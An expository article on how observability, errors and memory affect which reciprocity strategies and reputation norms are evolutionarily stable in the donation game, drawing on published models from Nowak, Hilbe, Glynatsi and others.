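# How observability and memory change which reciprocity norms are evolutionarily stable

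## The donation game, reputations and what it means for a norm to be stable

Reciprocity is the practice of making help depend on past conduct. Biologists, economists and mathematicians study it because it offers an explanation for why people routinely give up something to help non-relatives they may never meet again. Under direct reciprocity, an agent treats a partner according to how that partner has treated it. Under indirect reciprocity, the agent relies on the partner's reputation, which reflects how the partner has treated others. Reputations require a social norm, a rule by which observers label a donor good or bad after seeing the donor act. Researchers use evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how successful behaviour spreads by inheritance or imitation, to work out which of the many possible norms survive once agents can copy more successful behaviour. Their survival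 depends heavily on what agents can observe and how much of it they remember.

### The donation game

Nearly all of this theory rests on the donation game. One agent, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another agent, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Helping counts as cooperation (C) and refusing as defection (D). *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) uses b = 5 and c = 1 in its main simulations. With these values, if two agents each take a turn as donor to the other, both end with 4 if they both help and 0 if they both refuse. If only one helps, the helper ends with −1 and the other with 5.

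Now suppose that nobody can respond to past behavior. A share x of a large population always helps (ALLC) and the rest never help (ALLD). Everyone meets helpers equally often, so everyone receives 5x on average, but helpers also lose 1. Refusers therefore average 1 more than helpers at every value of x. When nine in ten agents help, helpers average 3.5 and refusers 4.5.

In most models, this gap changes the population over time through payoff-biased copying, in which agents tend to adopt the strategies of those who earn more. In the version that Hilbe and colleagues use, a random agent i compares itself with a random role model j and adopts j's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s(πj − πi))), where πi and πj are their payoffs and s is the strength of selection. With s = 1 and a payoff gap of 1, a helper who looks at a refuser switches 73% of the time, and a refuser who looks at a helper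 switches 27% of the time. Occasionally an agent instead picks a strategy at random, which lets new or extinct strategies enter the population. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) uses a similar process, in which each agent copies a group member chosen with probability proportional to that member's accumulated payoff. Agents in both models can copy a strategy without understanding why it earns more. The population moves from universal help, where everyone averages 4, to universal refusal, where everyone gets zero.

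### Stability and the two thresholds

A rule is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, its followers earn more than any vanishingly small minority that switches to another rule, so the alternative cannot spread. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) use this strict test in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, where a tie does not count as stable. In the game above, ALLD passes the test. ALLC fails because a lone refuser among helpers earns 5 while the helpers earn 4.

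Reciprocity alters the sums by making future payoffs depend on present conduct. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, reduced each form of it to a contest between two strategies. For direct reciprocity he let the same pair meet repeatedly, with a chance w of another round after each one, and set ALLD against tit for tat (help first, then copy the partner's previous move). Two tit-for-tat players collect b − c in every round, and they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A defector who meets tit for tat collects b once and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat therefore holds its ground when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

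w > c/b.

In the example, tit for tat resists invasion by defectors only if the chance of meeting again, w, exceeds 0.2. At w = 0.5, tit for tat earns 8 against itself, while a defector earns 5 against it. At w = 0.1, tit for tat earns about 4.4 and the defector still earns 5, so defection spreads.

For indirect reciprocity the quantity that matters is q, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. Nowak's cooperators help unless they know the other to be a defector. Among themselves they earn b − c, while a defector in their midst gets b only from those who have not heard about it, which comes to b(1 − q). Cooperation resists when b − c > b(1 − q), or

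q > c/b.

At q = 0.5, the payoffs are 4 and 2.5. The threshold is again 0.2, and when w = q the two payoff tables differ only by a constant factor. A reputation that others know can therefore play the same role as future interactions with the same partner.

These conditions are necessary, and they make cooperation look somewhat easier to sustain than it is. Nowak leaves out mistakes. For indirect reciprocity, he also assumes that whatever a donor knows about a recipient's reputation is true, and that refusing to help a defector never damages the donor's own reputation. Whether the last assumption holds depends on the social norm.

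ALLD remains stable even above the threshold, because a lone reciprocator among defectors helps some of them and gets no help back. Where the population ends up therefore depends on its starting mixture, and the set of starting mixtures that lead to a state is called that state's basin of attraction. Nowak's payoffs imply that reciprocators earn more than defectors once their share of the population exceeds c(1 − q)/(q(b − c)), or the same expression with w in place of q. This share falls as q rises, so better knowledge of reputations keeps enlarging the basin of cooperation after cooperation has become stable. With b = 5 and c = 1, reciprocators need three quarters of the population when q = 0.25, one quarter when q = 0.5 and less than 3% when q = 0.9.

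Stability requires a strict payoff advantage because a strategy that only ties with the norm can still spread. In a population of tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes, an ALLC agent behaves just as its neighbours do and earns the same payoff. Its share can grow by chance, and defectors can then exploit it; Nowak mentions cycles between ALLD, tit for tat and ALLC. Occasional mistakes break the tie because there are then always a few agents in bad standing, whom an ALLC agent helps and a discriminator (an agent who helps the good and refuses the bad) does not.

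Whether a norm is stable also depends on which alternatives the model allows. Glynatsi and colleagues assume that the whole population shares one opinion of each agent. A deviant can then change how it acts but not how others judge it, so they need to test a norm only against other ways of acting. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), individuals form their own opinions and can adopt different norms, so a rival may be a different way of judging. Pacheco and colleagues simulate 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with a single norm, and after a conflict the loser's norm shifts towards the winner's. A norm that succeeds in this contest between groups need not resist a deviant within its own group. The updating process also matters. In Dubey and Chakraborty's simulations in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*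 (2026), agents who went by reputation either coexisted with other types or took over, depending on whether reputations and experiences changed across the whole population at once or only locally.

### Four meanings of information

The q in Nowak's formula combines several factors that can vary separately. Observability covers two of them, how many actions others see and how accurately they see them.

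Hilbe and colleagues model observability directly. The donor and recipient always learn what the donor did, and every other agent learns it with some probability, set at 0.9 in their main runs. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that missing information affects both donors and observers. A donor may have to decide without knowing the recipient's reputation, and an observer may have to judge a donor's refusal without knowing whether the recipient deserved it. Earlier work had dealt only with the donor's ignorance.

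An execution error occurs when an agent does the opposite of what it intended, for instance because it lacks the resources to help. An assessment error occurs when an observer assigns the opposite label to the one its norm prescribes. Either can give a well-meaning agent a bad reputation, but the recipient loses the benefit of 5 only when the error is in execution. Better monitoring can eliminate assessment errors but not execution errors, because an observer who sees an accidental refusal perfectly still sees a refusal. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) also distinguishes perception errors, in which the observer misreads the act but correctly judges what it thinks it saw. An observer who approves of everyone is unaffected by perception errors but can still make assessment errors. When almost everyone is in good standing, the two have similar effects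 because the label then depends mainly on the act. Error rates vary between models. Pacheco and colleagues set both execution and assessment errors at one in a thousand, while Hilbe and colleagues let observers misperceive one act in twenty.

Memory is how much of the past a rule takes into account when an agent decides or judges. Tit for tat uses only the partner's last move. A reputation reduces an agent's past to a label, and norms differ in how much of that past they use. Under a second-order norm, observers judge a donor by its latest act and the recipient's current label, ignoring the donor's earlier record. Under a third-order norm, they also consider the donor's previous label, so older conduct still has some influence. Even with only two labels, at third order there are 256 ways of judging and 16 ways of acting, which combine into 4,096 strategies. Longer records do not necessarily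 increase cooperation. Pacheco and colleagues cite a finding from online trade that publishing a seller's detailed feedback history did no more for cooperation than publishing the latest rating, though this comes from one kind of market.

Observers may also disagree. Under public assessment, everyone holds the same opinion of each agent, while under private assessment each observer forms its own. Everyone can agree and still be wrong, because in the classic models a single observer judges each act and passes the verdict on to everybody, so a misjudgement reaches the whole population. Two observers can also watch the same act without error, apply the same norm, and still label the donor differently because they already disagreed about the recipient. Hilbe and colleagues record these differences in an image matrix, which shows for every pair of agents whether the first considers the second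 good. Some arrangements fall between full agreement and full independence. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) compares solitary observation, simultaneous observation, gossip and public assessment.

### Four ways for a norm to be harsh

Words such as "strict" and "forgiving" are just as vague, and measuring how much payoff an agent loses by being in bad standing helps to make them precise. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate the long-run payoff difference between an agent who is currently good and one who is currently bad. If everyone is a discriminator, opinions are public, and observers judge by a second-order norm, the difference is exactly b. This is because agents give and receive equally often, so on average an agent receives once before its next act as donor replaces its label. In the example, a good reputation is worth 5, and keeping it by helping a good recipient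 reduces the donor's payoff by 1.

A harsh norm may take away good standing at the slightest offence, and in most models a single refusal to help a good recipient is enough. By the calculation above, if errors are negligible, helping remains the better choice as long as 5 times the chance of losing good standing for a refusal exceeds 1, so observers could overlook almost four in five such refusals. A norm can also be made more lenient by replacing the two labels with a finer scale, as *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* does, so that one lapse need not give an agent a bad reputation.

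A norm can also be harsher by making the loss last longer. If observers restore a bad donor's good standing only half of the time when the donor helps a good recipient, the loss from bad standing doubles to 10 when errors are rare. Glynatsi and colleagues call such norms "sticky". Stickiness strengthens the incentive to follow the norm, but it also prolongs the losses of those who fall into bad standing through an error. The extra incentive is hardly needed when the benefit is five times the cost, though it might be when the benefit is barely above the cost.

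Observers may or may not condemn an agent for helping a bad recipient. If they do not, a discriminator who refuses a bad recipient ends up 1 ahead of an agent who helps, because it saves the cost of helping. If they do, and also approve of the refusal, the helper loses its good standing as well and the gap grows to 6. Condemnation therefore makes indiscriminate helpers fall behind much faster, but it also takes away the good reputation of an agent who helps someone others wrongly consider bad.

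Finally, agents may respond to a bad recipient by refusing or by punishing. A donor who refuses keeps c. In Glynatsi and colleagues' model of costly punishment, the donor gives up α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β. If β is 3, bad standing lowers an agent's payoff by 5 + 3 = 8 when a single act of help restores good standing. But agents will punish only if observers think less of donors who merely refuse, so punishment needs a more demanding norm.

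These features need not go together, and stern judging is the standard example. Under this norm, it is good to help good agents and refuse bad ones, and bad to refuse good agents or help bad ones. The norm is harsh towards anyone who helps a bad agent, but an offender recovers at once by helping the next good recipient or refusing the next bad one. Pacheco and colleagues describe this combination as "implacable punishment" with "prompt forgiving". Hilbe and colleagues call the same norm "too strict and unforgiving" when information is private and noisy. They are referring to how badly a population of stern judges recovers from a single disagreement about one of its members. When observers all agree, stern judging lets an offender redeem itself about as fast as any norm can.

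## Direct reciprocity: how mistakes and memory reward forgiveness

Nowak's condition for tit for tat, w > c/b, assumes that nobody makes mistakes. In a long relationship somebody eventually will, and how the partners respond determines how much they keep cooperating. In every round of the games below, both players choose whether to help. With b = 5 and c = 1 as before, each player earns 4 from a round of mutual help. Unless a chance w of another round is given, the games go on indefinitely and payoffs are averages per round.

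### One mistaken refusal

Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit for tat and have been helping each other, and then Ann refuses by mistake. In the next round Ben copies her refusal, while Ann copies his help from the round before. In the round after that, Ann refuses and Ben helps. They keep alternating, and each averages 2 per round instead of 4. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) call such episodes "vendettas" in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*.

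When two tit-for-tat players are taking turns refusing, a second mistake can end the feud or deepen it. If the player due to refuse helps by accident, both are soon helping again. If the player due to help refuses by accident, both refuse until someone makes another mistake. The two kinds of mistake are equally likely, so over a long game the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual help, a quarter in mutual refusal and half in alternation, for a cooperation rate of one half. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this rate, because feuds end only through further mistakes. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the good and bad spells alike. Tit-for-tat players do better only if their relationship is likely to end before either makes a mistake. Misreading a partner's help as refusal has the same effect as a real refusal, since the player retaliates in both cases.

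Grim trigger is an unforgiving strategy whose players help until somebody refuses and then refuse for good. Baek and colleagues use a version that looks back one round, in which a player helps only if both players helped last time. After one player refuses by mistake, both refuse until they both help by accident in the same round. If each errs once in a hundred moves, a spell of mutual help lasts about 50 rounds and the breakdown that follows lasts about 10,000. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) lists how often each of the 16 simplest strategies cooperates with itself when errors are rare. The rate is one half for tit for tat and zero for grim trigger.

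Mistakes also determine which rivals can invade. Without them, an ALLC player among tit-for-tat players earns the same as they do. If players err once in a hundred moves, the ALLC player earns about 3.9 per round because it never prolongs a cycle of retaliation, while the tit-for-tat players earn 2 from one another. Errors therefore strongly favour ALLC here, but they favour discriminators over ALLC when the discriminators share opinions. Once ALLC has spread, ALLD can return.

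Baek and colleagues followed this cycle in a simulated population of 100 that could choose among ALLD, ALLC, tit for tat and its exact opposite. In the case they illustrate, the whole population played ALLD 61.9% of the time. A single ALLC player has an advantage among tit-for-tat players, and a single ALLD player has one among ALLC players. But a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors has nobody to cooperate with, so at least two must be present before the strategy has an advantage.

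### How much forgiveness selection allows

Ann and Ben can end their feud without waiting for another accident if one of them lets a refusal pass. Under generous tit for tat, a player always returns help, and forgives a refusal with probability q by helping anyway. The feud then has a chance q of ending each round, so it lasts 1/q rounds on average. A little forgiveness achieves most of the gain. With one error in a hundred moves, players help each other half of the time if they never forgive, 92% of the time if they forgive one refusal in ten, and 98.8% of the time if they forgive eight in ten.

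How far can Ben go before Ann does better by exploiting him? Let x be the share of rounds in which Ann helps. Ben always helps after her help and helps with probability q after her refusal, so he helps in a share q + (1 − q)x of rounds. Ann's average payoff is therefore

5[q + (1 − q)x] − x = 5q + [5(1 − q) − 1]x.

If the last bracket is positive, every additional act of help raises Ann's payoff, however she arranges her moves, and she does best by always helping. If it is negative, she does best by never helping. The bracket stays at or above zero as long as

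q ≤ 1 − c/b,

which is 0.8 in the example. At exactly 0.8, Ann earns 4 whatever she does. Errors give the players a reason to forgive, and the stakes set the limit. When the benefit is only twice the cost, the limit falls to 0.5, and when it is 1.25 times the cost it falls to 0.2.

The limit on forgiveness falls further if the relationship may end after any round, because the 5 that a defector collects in the first round then counts for more. The limit becomes 1 − c/(wb), which is 0.6 at w = 0.5 and zero at w = 0.2. The zero point is Nowak's threshold for tit for tat, which never forgives. Errors also lower the limit, but by less. If Ben carries out the wrong move with probability ε, Ann sees less difference between how he responds to help and how he responds to refusal, and the limit becomes 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b). This is 0.796 when he errs once in a hundred moves and 0.75 when he errs once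 in ten. Errors thus make forgiveness more valuable but slightly reduce how much of it is safe.

A population that stays within this limit is safe from ALLD, but more forgiving players can still invade. Among players who forgive half of all refusals and err once in a hundred moves, an ALLC player earns only about 0.014 more per round than they do, compared with 1.9 more among strict tit-for-tat players. Selection this weak matters less than chance, so the population's average forgiveness drifts, and defectors return once it passes the limit.

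Resisting ALLD is also a fairly lenient test, because subtler rivals exist. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for robust strategies, meaning those that selection never helps a rival replace in a finite population. They started from strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. When a co-player's refusals to cooperate reduce payoffs below the 4 each that full cooperation would bring, tit for tat makes both players lose equally. Generous tit for tat at its limit leaves the co-player's payoff at 4, so the generous player bears the whole loss. They found that under weak selection the robust strategies lie between these two, and that in a large population the co-player must lose at least half as much as the generous player.

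For players who respond only to the last move, with b = 5 and c = 1, that rule means forgiving some refusals but no more than about 36% of them. This limit is far below 80% because the test also covers rivals who help their own kind and refuse everybody else. In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, where populations could explore every strategy with one round of memory, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

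### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift ends a feud differently. A player repeats its last move if the partner helped and changes it if the partner refused, which means it helps whenever both players did the same thing in the last round. When Ann refuses by mistake, she earns 5, so she refuses again, while Ben, who was exploited, switches to refusing. Since both have now done badly, both switch, and mutual help resumes two rounds after the mistake.

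An ALLD player who meets win-stay, lose-shift receives help in every second round, because the partner keeps switching. It therefore averages b/2, while the residents earn b − c from one another. The residents come out ahead when

b > 2c.

If cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 5, two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 4 each per round, while a defector playing against one of them averages 2.5. If the benefit were only 1.5 times the cost, the defector would earn more. Murase and colleagues note that only three of the 16 simplest strategies cooperate fully with themselves when errors are rare, and that win-stay, lose-shift is the only one of the three that can be an equilibrium.

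Win-stay, lose-shift's main advantage over generous tit for tat is that it exploits unconditional cooperators (ALLC). When a win-stay, lose-shift player accidentally refuses to help an ALLC partner, the partner keeps helping, so the player goes on refusing. The ALLC player is exploited in about half of all rounds and averages 1.5 per round, while its partner earns 4. Selection therefore removes ALLC players quickly, which prevents defectors from returning by their usual route. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported the strategy's unexpected success in simulations with mutation and selection.

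The table shows Ann's and Ben's moves, in that order, when both use the same strategy and Ann mistakenly refuses to help. The last column gives the long-run share of moves in which players help if each makes a mistake once in a hundred moves.

| Strategy of both players | Mistake | Next round | Round after | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | 50% |
| Grim trigger | D, C | D, D | D, D | 1.5% |
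| Generous tit for tat, q = 0.8 | D, C | C, C (80% of the time) | C, C | 98.8% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | 97.1% |

Win-stay, lose-shift becomes less common when the cost of cooperation is high relative to its benefit. Baek and colleagues found that at a low cost, their simulated population used it 26.0% of the time and always defect (ALLD) 10.9%. When the cost was more than half the benefit, win-stay, lose-shift fell to 7.8% and ALLD rose to 26.6%. With a low cost and strong selection, almost the whole population used win-stay, lose-shift.

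Players can adapt the strategy to higher costs by restarting cooperation less readily. If they help after a round of mutual refusal only with probability x, ALLD gains no advantage as long as x is below (b − c)/c. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 3, x must be below two thirds. But players who restart a little more readily than their neighbours recover faster from mistakes and earn more, so they spread until x exceeds this limit and defectors can return. The same pressure towards leniency undermines generous tit for tat.

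### What counts as stable when mistakes happen

When no one makes mistakes, none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that the same is true of every pure strategy, meaning every rule that never randomises.

Tit for tat can lose ground to a more forgiving rule even when nobody makes mistakes. Among tit-for-tat players who never err, a player who refuses only after two refusals in a row (tit for two tats) behaves like everybody else and earns the same. This changes if a few suspicious players appear, who open with a refusal and then play tit for tat. A suspicious player and a tit-for-tat player take turns refusing each other. With a tit-for-two-tats player, who lets the first refusal pass, the suspicious player helps from the second round on.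 Tit for two tats therefore earns more than tit for tat. The argument applies generally because two rules can behave identically until a third creates a situation in which they differ and the newcomer does better.

Mistakes remove this loophole because they make every situation occur sooner or later. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

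Tit for tat fails this requirement because, after Ann's mistake, Ben would do better to help and restore cooperation than to retaliate and start a feud. Win-stay, lose-shift meets it when b > 2c and further rounds are likely enough. After a one-sided refusal, both players are supposed to refuse once, and a player who helped instead would lose c and only prolong the breakdown. ALLD also meets the requirement, since players who always refuse never return help.

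Grim trigger is also stable if mistakes are so rare that most relationships end without one. After cooperation breaks down, helping a grim-trigger player brings nothing back unless that player errs in the same round. In a very long game such errors do happen, so a player who keeps helping does better. With b = 5 and c = 1, an ALLC player averages about 0.67 per round against grim-trigger players, who earn almost nothing from one another. Unforgiving rules are therefore more stable when a relationship is likely to contain fewer mistakes.

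Stability alone does not favour forgiving strategies over harsh ones. García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* that repetition can sustain cooperative strategies, but uncooperative strategies can also be stable. Which strategy a population reaches, and how long it stays there, depends on the evolutionary process and the strategies available to players.

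### Remembering more than one round

The strategies described so far, apart from tit for two tats, need at most one round of memory. A memory-one strategy specifies the chance of helping after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Murase and colleagues list the 16 that never randomise. With two rounds of memory, there are 16 possible histories and 65,536 strategies that never randomise, and longer memory allows far more. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller families of strategies that still capture reciprocity.

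Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, study reactive-n strategies, which depend only on the partner's last n moves. Tit for tat and generous tit for tat are reactive-1 strategies, and tit for two tats is a reactive-2 strategy. Counting strategies are reactive-n strategies that use only the number of times the partner helped in the last n rounds. With n = 2, for example, a player using a counting strategy treats a partner who refused and then helped the same as one who helped and then refused.

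Glynatsi and colleagues ask which of these strategies are partner strategies. Players with a partner strategy are never the first to refuse, and no opponent can earn more against them than the payoff of full mutual cooperation. Checking this directly would mean comparing infinitely many deviations, but two results make the number finite. If Ben ignores some part of the history, Ann gains nothing by taking it into account, so against a reactive-n player she needs to consider only her own last n moves. She also gains nothing by randomising. That leaves 16 deviations to check when n = 2 and at most 256 when n = 3, and many of them are redundant.

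For n = 2 in the donation game, the only deviations that matter are always refusing and alternating between helping and refusing. To make always refusing unprofitable, Ben's probability of helping after two refusals can be at most 1 − c/b, as in generous tit for tat. To make alternating unprofitable, his probability of helping after one refusal in the last two rounds, averaged over the two possible orders, can be at most 1 − c/(2b). With b = 5 and c = 1, the limits are 0.8 and 0.9. Tit for two tats exceeds the second limit because its players always help after a single refusal. A player who alternates against them gains 5 every round and loses 1 every other round, averaging 4.5 per round, more than the 4 from cooperating.

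For counting strategies the rule extends to any length of memory. If the partner has refused k times in the last n rounds, the chance of helping may be at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b).

A longer memory lets players spread the smallest effective punishment for a refusal over more rounds, but it does not make the total punishment smaller. A player who remembers ten rounds may still help 98% of the time after one refusal, 90% after five and 80% after ten. Each refusal stays in memory for n rounds and lowers the chance of help by at least c/(nb) in each of them. At that minimum, the offender loses c/b acts of help in total, which are worth exactly the c it saved by refusing.

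Counting looks as good as remembering the order for sustaining cooperation once it is established. To test whether cooperation would evolve in the first place, Glynatsi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 that started from ALLD, with a benefit of twice the cost. New strategies appeared one at a time with randomly drawn probabilities, and each either took over the population or died out. Longer memory, up to three rounds, clearly raised the cooperation rate when strategies could respond to the order of the partner's moves, but made almost no difference when they could only count.

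In both cases the cooperation rate closely followed the share of time the population spent with partner strategies, and it was high only when partners evolved. The order of events therefore matters for reaching cooperation but hardly matters for keeping it. Observers who judge strangers by several past acts face the same choice between a tally and a sequence.

How much a longer memory helps depends on the error rate and on how long relationships last. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, varied both and calculated, for each family of strategies, the benefit-to-cost ratio above which players cooperate more than half the time in the long run. In a large population where everybody is equally likely to meet, with endless games and no mistakes, the ratio for strategies that never randomise is 5 if they are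 reactive-1 and about 2.2 if they are memory-one.

Any execution error, however rare, eliminates the benefit of repetition for the reactive-1 family, because its only reciprocators are tit-for-tat players and their opposites. In the memory-one family, the benefit survives low error rates, but at higher ones repetition makes cooperation less common than in single encounters. Among strategies that randomise, taking one's own moves into account helps when errors are rare and relationships long, while reacting only to the partner does better when errors are frequent or relationships short.

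Sun and colleagues also found that longer memory lowers the required ratio in endless games. The advantage disappears when another round is unlikely, because players rarely accumulate enough history to use. These figures describe families under weak selection, where payoffs barely affect who is copied and every strategy is about equally common. They show how a typical mixture of strategies behaves, but provide little evidence about whether any particular one is stable. The strength of selection may explain why Sun and colleagues find that randomising generally does not help, while Baek and colleagues, who used strong selection, found that it helped reactive players a good deal when cooperating reduced their own payoff only slightly. Generous tit for tat requires randomising, and strong selection gives it time to dominate.

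### Remembering payoffs when copying others

Agents in these models use memory both to choose a move and to judge which strategies are worth copying. Most models limit the first kind of memory to about one round but leave the second unlimited, so an agent who can recall only its partner's last move still knows everyone's average payoff over all games. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2023) examines what happens when agents compare only the payoffs from their last round.

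Consider one ALLD player among generous tit-for-tat players. In their last round the residents almost always earned b − c. The defector earned b if its partner happened to help and nothing otherwise. When selection is strong, agents copy whoever earned more, and the size of the difference is irrelevant. Defection therefore spreads if the defector's partner helped in the last round more than half of the time. With a chance w of another round, this gives a new limit on forgiveness,

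q < 1 − 1/(2w),

which approaches one half when w is close to 1. The benefit and cost have dropped out. In the running example, players who compare long-run averages can afford to forgive 80% of refusals, and players who compare only their last payoffs can afford 50%. Larger benefits no longer buy more tolerance, because a defector who was lucky once looks successful however poorly it does on average.

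The simulations show the same pattern. With a benefit of three times the cost, cooperation reached 52% when agents compared average payoffs and 37% when they compared last-round payoffs. With a benefit of ten times the cost, it reached 98% and 51%. At that higher benefit, a population of defectors gave way after an average of 159 new strategies when agents compared average payoffs, and 798 when they compared last-round payoffs. Cooperative populations were also less robust when agents compared last-round payoffs.

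A little extra memory repairs most of the damage. If agents average their last two rounds and the benefit exceeds twice the cost, a defector looks better than a cooperator only if it received help both times. The chance of that is q², so forgiveness is safe up to q ≈ 0.71. In simulations with two or more remembered payoffs, cooperation came close to the level under full memory. If agents compare averages over a whole relationship with a single partner, the limit on forgiveness returns to 1 − c/b. Remembering too few payoffs makes evolved players less generous even when nobody errs and every move is visible.

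### Large populations and rare mistakes

Most of these simulations use around 100 agents, and population size affects which strategies selection favours. Murase and colleagues contrast partners with rivals, who never earn less than their co-player. ALLD, grim trigger and tit for tat are rival strategies. In a small population, reducing a competitor's payoff improves an agent's relative position, so selection tends to favour rivals. Selection favours partners when the population is large and the benefit is high. Accordingly, Murase and colleagues found that dividing a population into small groups raised cooperation when the benefit was small and lowered it when the benefit was large.

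Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated much larger populations, of up to 100,000 agents, and varied how often agents tried new strategies. With 1,000 agents, one in a hundred of whom adopted a random strategy at each step, memory-one strategies reached the highest possible payoff in every version of the prisoner's dilemma he tested, and memory-two strategies did so in other social dilemmas. In some of those other games, players must take turns to get the best outcome, but with memory-one strategies the same player tended to keep the better role for long stretches. In the donation game, cooperation stayed high even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit, whereas earlier studies had generally found that cooperation needs a low cost.

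Nowak attributes the difference to how cooperation breaks down. Populations of reciprocators usually fail because they drift into being too lenient, which lets defectors invade. Frequent experimentation slows that drift in a large population, where many strategies coexist, but it shortens cooperative periods in a population of 100.

The result depends on several conditions. Payoffs must influence copying fairly strongly but not overwhelmingly, and experimentation must be frequent, but not so frequent that it outweighs selection. New strategies must often have probabilities near 0 or 1, and Nowak reports that drawing the probabilities evenly between 0 and 1 greatly reduces the effect. Baek and colleagues had already found something similar on a smaller scale. Cooperation rose sharply at intermediate costs when they drew new strategies with probabilities mostly near 0 or 1 and cut the error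 rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

Players in Nowak's simulations also make few errors, deviating from a firm intention only about once in ten thousand moves. When cooperation costs 99.7% of the benefit, a player who responds only to the partner's last move can safely forgive fewer than three refusals in a thousand. At Nowak's error rate, even that much forgiveness keeps cooperation at about 97%, because feuds seldom begin. With one error in a hundred, no amount of forgiveness would be safe, and such players could not sustain cooperation at all.

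## Image scoring: judging people only by whether they helped

Tit for tat works only when the same partners meet again. Among strangers, the nearest equivalent is to copy what the recipient last did to somebody else. Image scoring makes this possible with very little information, because an observer who labels help good and refusal bad needs to see only the act. But discriminators who judge this way have much the same problem as two tit-for-tat players after a mistake, because every refusal, even a deserved one, gives somebody a reason to refuse the refuser.

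### Nowak and Sigmund's model

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every agent a score that starts at zero, rises by one when the agent helps and falls by one when it refuses. Receiving help leaves the score unchanged. A strategy is a number k, and a donor helps if the recipient's score is at least k. Scores range from −5 to +5, so an agent with k = −5 always helps and one with k = +6 never does. An agent with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

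In their first simulation, 100 agents formed 125 random pairs per generation, so each agent took part in 2.5 encounters on average, as donor or recipient. Helping reduced the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and these inherited the strategy but not the score. After 166 generations every agent had k = 0. Agents almost never met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity cannot explain the result.

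Cooperation was less stable when one offspring in a thousand adopted a random strategy and each generation had 300 pairs. Cooperative populations with k = 0 or −1 drifted towards k = −4 or −5, which means helping almost anyone. Defectors then invaded, and discriminators eventually displaced them. When Nowak and Sigmund removed unconditional helpers from the available strategies, cooperation lasted much longer.

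They also limited what agents could see, so that only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers updated their opinion of a donor. Agents treated a stranger as having a score of zero. Cooperative strategies (k of 0 or less) made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Ten onlookers are more than half of the bystanders in a group of 20 and about a tenth in a group of 100.

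To find out how much information cooperation requires, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to two labels that depend only on an agent's last act as donor. Discriminators can resist defectors only if q, the chance of knowing the recipient's label, exceeds c/b, the threshold that Nowak later included among his five rules. Agents must also live long enough for a bad label to matter. The average number of rounds, in each of which an agent is either donor or recipient, has to exceed

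(bq + c)/(bq − c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, that is 1.5 rounds if everybody knows every label, 2.3 if q = 0.5, and 9 if q = 0.25.

Nowak and Sigmund compared discriminators who differed in how readily they helped strangers, meaning recipients they knew nothing about. The more trusting ones gain ground whenever discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, where c is what a donor gives up by helping and b is what the recipient gains. A donor who refuses a stranger saves c but loses its good label, which is worth more than c when discriminators exceed that share. But the same calculation applies when the recipient is a known defector, so a donor would also do better by helping defectors.

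### Why a justified refusal does not pay

Suppose a share x of the population are discriminators, everyone sees every act, and lives are long. A good label is worth 5 to a donor if everyone is a discriminator, so here it is worth 5x, and the donor pays 1 for it by helping. Helping is therefore worth

5x − 1

compared with refusing. The recipient's label appears nowhere in this expression. If discriminators make up more than a fifth of the population, a donor does best to help everybody, including defectors. If they make up less, it does best to help nobody. At no value of x does a donor earn most by helping the good and refusing the bad, which is what discriminators do.

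When a discriminator meets a defector, it refuses to help and saves 1, but observers label it bad. The next discriminator it meets refuses it, so it loses 5, and that second discriminator now has a bad label too. An ALLC agent loses 1 by helping the defector but keeps its good label, so it never sets off such a chain and earns more than the discriminators around it. ALLC agents therefore spread until discriminators make up only a fifth of the population. If the discriminators' share falls below that, defectors earn more than everyone else. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, call this weakness the scoring dilemma.

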